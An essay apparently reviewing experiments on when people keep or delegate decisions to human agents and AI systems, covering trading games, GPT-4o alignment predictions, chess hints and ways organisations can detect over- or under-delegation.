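Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, had uninformed participants choose between delegating a decision to an informed participant and making it themselves after hearing that participant's advice. In one game, delegating was worse for the decision-maker than deciding with even useless advice. Almost all decision-makers kept their authority, and the advisers told the truth. In the other game, a fully strategic adviser would have revealed nothing, so delegation was better in theory. Most decision-makers delegated. Those who did not seem to have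 expected advisers to be less than fully strategic, and their advisers did reveal part of what they knew.

In *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026), 466 participants in Amsterdam played managers and workers choosing among projects A, B and C. Only the worker knew which of four situations they were in. In three, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, A was best for the manager and C for the worker, with B as a compromise. The manager could keep the decision and hear the worker's message, or delegate it and rule out some projects.

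The table shows what managers did when they had to delegate. The points follow from the game's payoffs if the worker cares only about his own payoff.

| Chance of conflict | Manager's average if only A is allowed | If A and B are allowed | If all three are allowed | Managers who allowed one / two / three projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50 | 67.5 | 72.5 | 5% / 29% / 66% |
| 40% | 64 | 70 | 60 | 23% / 64% / 14% |
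| 60% | 82.7 | 73.3 | 43.3 | 42% / 45% / 13% |

Most managers allowed the best number of projects when the chance of conflict was 25 or 40 percent. When it was 60 percent, more than half gave the worker too much freedom.

When managers could choose between asking workers for advice and delegating the decision to them, they kept the decision in 63 to 71 percent of cases. This choice was usually reasonable, judging by earlier rounds in which the researchers imposed each arrangement in turn. In those rounds, managers earned significantly more by keeping the decision when the chance of conflict was 40 percent, and the difference was not significant at the other two levels. But at 60 percent, managers did worse under both arrangements than if they had ignored the workers and always picked A.

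Managers also rejected some good advice. When the chance of conflict was 25 percent, 54 percent of workers in the conflict situation recommended C. If every worker who shared the manager's preference for C also recommended it, as most did, a manager advised to choose C would average 68 points by choosing C and 42 by choosing A. Managers who received this advice followed it only about half the time.

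The workers could describe the situation or recommend a project. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof cite a 2018 study by Özer, Subramanian and Wang as evidence that giving advice may produce different levels of trust and trustworthiness than sharing information does.

### Disliking being overruled

Some people keep control because they value it for its own sake. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority* with a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model. In the game, the principal could give her authority to the agent before either of them investigated the projects.

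When the agent's favourite project was nearly as good for the principal as her own, she could expect to earn more by delegating, because the agent would then work harder. Principals delegated in only about 40 percent of these cases. Their forecasts of the agents' effort were reasonable, and by those forecasts, delegating would have earned them more in a clear majority of cases.

Fehr and colleagues found that a dislike of being overruled was an important reason for people's reluctance to delegate. Principals who delegated sometimes learned which project was best for them and then watched the agent choose another. They were then less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had learned nothing but had earned the same from the agent's choice. In a separate treatment, principals stayed uninformed whenever they delegated, so the agent could not overrule them. They delegated significantly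 more often in this treatment, even though delegating was less profitable.

Giving up authority also discouraged effort. Between 30 and 50 percent of subordinates made no effort, though a little would almost always have been worthwhile. People might react the same way when an AI system has the final say. Their effort would then fall by more than the model by Athey and colleagues predicts from self-interest alone.

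### Why people preferred an AI adviser to a delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three forms of AI help in a trading game. Players traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player valued the chips differently. On each turn, one player offered a trade and the other two accepted or declined. The 243 participants played three games, each with a different form of help from the same model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adviser recommended a move, the coach commented on a move the player had drafted, and the delegate made a move for the player, who could not veto it. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help.

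| Help available | Share of the possible group gain achieved | Players who would choose it again | Offers made using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 54.3% | 44% | 55% |
| Coach | 56.3% | 15% | 43% |
| Delegate | 62.1% | 19% | 49% |
| None | 53.7% | 21% | – |

Only access to the delegate produced a sizeable gain, and the evidence for it is suggestive at best. The gain is statistically significant on its own but not after correcting for three comparisons. The figure for groups without AI also comes from an earlier experiment with different participants.

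Zhu and colleagues attribute the gain to the trades the delegate offered. People tend to propose cautious, equal trades, while the delegate proposed larger, unequal ones that benefited both sides. In the adviser games, players could change such proposals before sending them, and they changed about 29 percent.

Editing alone does not seem to explain so large a difference. In the adviser games, about 39 percent of all offers were exactly as the model wrote them (71 percent of the 55 percent made with its help), compared with 49 percent in the delegate games. If the gain depended only on this share, access to the adviser should have produced about four-fifths of the delegate's gain, but it produced less than a tenth. The estimates are too imprecise to show whether something else contributed.

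Players who preferred the adviser often praised its effectiveness, and many also mentioned control or ease of use. One wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." Nobody had told the players that the model traded better than people do, so they had some reason to check its proposals before sending them.

A player could also benefit from the delegate without using it. In the delegate games, players who made all their own offers captured 21.8 percent of the possible gain on average, while those who delegated at least one offer captured 20.1 percent. In games without AI, the average was 17.9 percent. Players chose whether to delegate, so these figures do not show how delegating affected any one player's gain. But roughly half the total benefit went to players who had not delegated their offers. So a player who preferred the adviser was not necessarily acting against her own interest,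 even if the group would have gained from more delegation.

### Expecting the system to choose as one would oneself

People may also delegate too much because they misjudge what the system will do. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) asked 300 Americans to make nine choices involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy. The participants then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user and earned a bonus for each accurate prediction.

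Participants given 100 tokens to share with a stranger gave away 27 on average. They predicted the model would give 32, but it gave 49. In one risky bet, they staked 32 of 100 tokens and predicted the model would stake 36, but it staked 12. In every problem, the average prediction was about four to twelve times as far from the model's choice as from the participants' own.

Individual participants also projected their own preferences onto the model. In the sharing problem, when one participant gave away 10 more tokens than another, their prediction of what the model would give was about 3.5 tokens higher on average. The pattern also appeared in a sharing problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Participants who had more experience with AI, and those who took longer over their predictions, projected about as much as the rest.

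He and colleagues worked out what these beliefs would imply in a model of delegation, although their participants had no option to delegate. In the flood example, suppose a city's own priorities call for spending 40 million more than the average city would in the same circumstances, and the system spends what the average city would. Delegating gives a loss of 1,600, but a city that projects 40 percent of its difference onto the system expects to miss by only 24 million, for a loss of 576. That is less than the 833 it would lose by deciding alone, so it delegates. A city that projected the same share but whose priorities differed by 50 million would expect a loss of 900 from delegating, so it would keep the decision. It would lose 833, which is less than the first city's 1,600, even though the system fits its priorities less well.

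Improving the system can also leave such a user worse off. Suppose the city notices only half of the system's bias. If the bias is 60 million, the city thinks it is 30 million and expects a loss of 900 from delegating, so it decides alone and loses 833. If the provider then reduces the bias to 50 million, the city expects a loss of 625 from delegating, so it delegates and loses 2,500.

The gap between people and GPT-4o may be larger or smaller with newer models. The researchers also asked the model for an immediate answer and told it nothing about the user's preferences, which a real user could describe. He and colleagues expect projection to be more persistent than the gap, because people with different preferences will guess differently about the same answer.

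People delegate less when they dislike losing control and more when they overestimate the system's alignment. These effects may cancel out in the total number of decisions an organisation delegates, while people still delegate some of the wrong ones.

### Whom to ask and whom to let act

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied what people look for in an AI adviser. After 121 participants had completed a questionnaire about their values, they read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three advisers replied to each:

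- one recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and gave reasons based on those values;
- one recommended the same option for reasons that mattered less to the participant;
- one gave reasons based on the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

Participants most often wanted to ask the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite option. They chose it in 40 percent of cases, compared with 31 percent for the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 29 percent for the one that matched only their decision. They may have wanted to hear the case against their first inclination, which is a good use of an adviser, since one that agrees adds little. But the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so the "opposing" adviser may have agreed with a participant's actual view of a particular dilemma.

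The preference disappeared when participants considered the advisers for new tasks, such as responding to an apology, choosing a charity or screening job applicants. Those willing to let an adviser act for them split almost evenly among the three. Participants refused all three in 12 percent of cases when they would only consult the adviser, and in 38 percent when it would act for them in the same tasks. They refused all three in 27 percent of cases when the adviser would draft messages that they could review first, though those tasks were different.

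The tasks were hypothetical, and participants did not see how the advisers would handle them. The results show that people are more reluctant to delegate than to consult, but they do not show whether that reluctance was justified.

### Naming the move or flagging the moment

An adviser can also say only that a decision deserves attention and leave the answer to the user. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. In some games, an AI tool named the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments without naming a move. In a third set, it gave no help.

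Telling players which move to make improved that move the most, but players then made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed. Flagging the moment without naming a move helped less at first but also improved later moves. Both kinds of help led to better results than no help. Expert players got more than 70 percent of the benefit of named moves from flags alone, while weaker players got less.

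The later mistakes matter most when help is available only some of the time, such as when a system handles routine cases and leaves the unusual ones to a person. Flags also depend on a system that can identify critical moments and is not biased against reporting them. The chess tool met both conditions, but a biased adviser could influence a decision by leaving a critical moment unflagged.

### What usage figures leave out

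Anthropic's figures on how users and Claude Code divide planning and execution cover decisions within a session. They do not measure how often people hand over a whole task or whether people delegated wisely.

A firm can't tell from the share of tasks its staff delegate whether they delegate the right ones. Suppose an AI system would do 80 of the firm's 100 tasks better than the staff, and the staff delegate 80 tasks. They may have picked exactly the right 80. If they picked at random, they would misassign about 32 tasks, delegating 16 they should have kept and keeping 16 they should have delegated. At worst, they would misassign 40.

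Usage can also change without anybody judging the system differently. For example, people may delegate more to Claude Code only because auto mode became the default. To learn whether delegation was wise, an organisation has to compare the results of similar tasks done with advice and with delegation. A provider usually sees the session but not what happened afterwards.

### Detecting and correcting the errors

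To find out whether its staff keep too much control, an organisation can delegate to AI a random sample of the tasks they usually keep, limited to those where a mistake would be tolerable, and compare the results with those staff get on similar tasks. It can also check whether staff's changes to the AI's recommendations led to better results than the original recommendations would have. If the changes usually make things worse, staff are intervening too much.

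The best-supported remedy is to stop asking individuals to decide case by case whether to delegate. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, accuracy rose when the AI took over the cases where its confidence was high. Other changes increase delegation but may not improve results. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof found that managers delegated more often when they could limit the worker's options. At a 40 percent chance of conflict, managers delegated in 35 percent of cases with limits and 15 percent without. At a 60 percent chance, the figures were 29 and 6 percent. The choice without limits always came later in the session, so experience may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence or giving users a short time to veto a delegated action, but they tested neither.

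Excessive trust is harder to detect, because a user who trusts a system has little reason to check it. An organisation can ask users to predict what the system will do in sample cases before they see its choices. If the predictions resemble the users' own preferences more than the system's behaviour, the users are projecting. He et al. did not test ways to correct projection, but their results suggest that experience alone does not correct it. Their participants received no feedback during the experiment, so seeing the errors might still help.

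In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, accuracy scores helped people avoid bad systems. Limiting the available choices can also reduce the damage from misplaced trust. At a 60 percent chance of conflict, a manager who ruled out only project C could expect 73 points instead of 43, though allowing only A would have raised her expected score further.

An organisation can plant known errors among the proposals to see whether people approve them without checking. This is a more direct test than the approval rate. If a reviewer approves 20 out of 20 planted errors, the organisation can be fairly sure that she catches fewer than one in seven errors of that kind. The planted errors should resemble real ones, and somebody must remove them before they take effect.

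The chess experiment comes closest to testing a remedy, because flags led players to think for themselves at important moments. Similar flags could show software reviewers which few changes deserve close reading. But the chess players were choosing their own moves, not approving finished work, and they did not have to stay attentive through many routine approvals.

A system could also make the user commit to a plan before she sees the AI's opinion, as the coach did in the trading game. The coach's effect on the group's gain was too small to distinguish from chance. After hearing its comments, players kept their original offer about 70 percent of the time and their original response to another player's offer 96 percent of the time. Asking for a plan first may therefore stop people from accepting the AI's proposal without thought, but leave them just as attached to their own.
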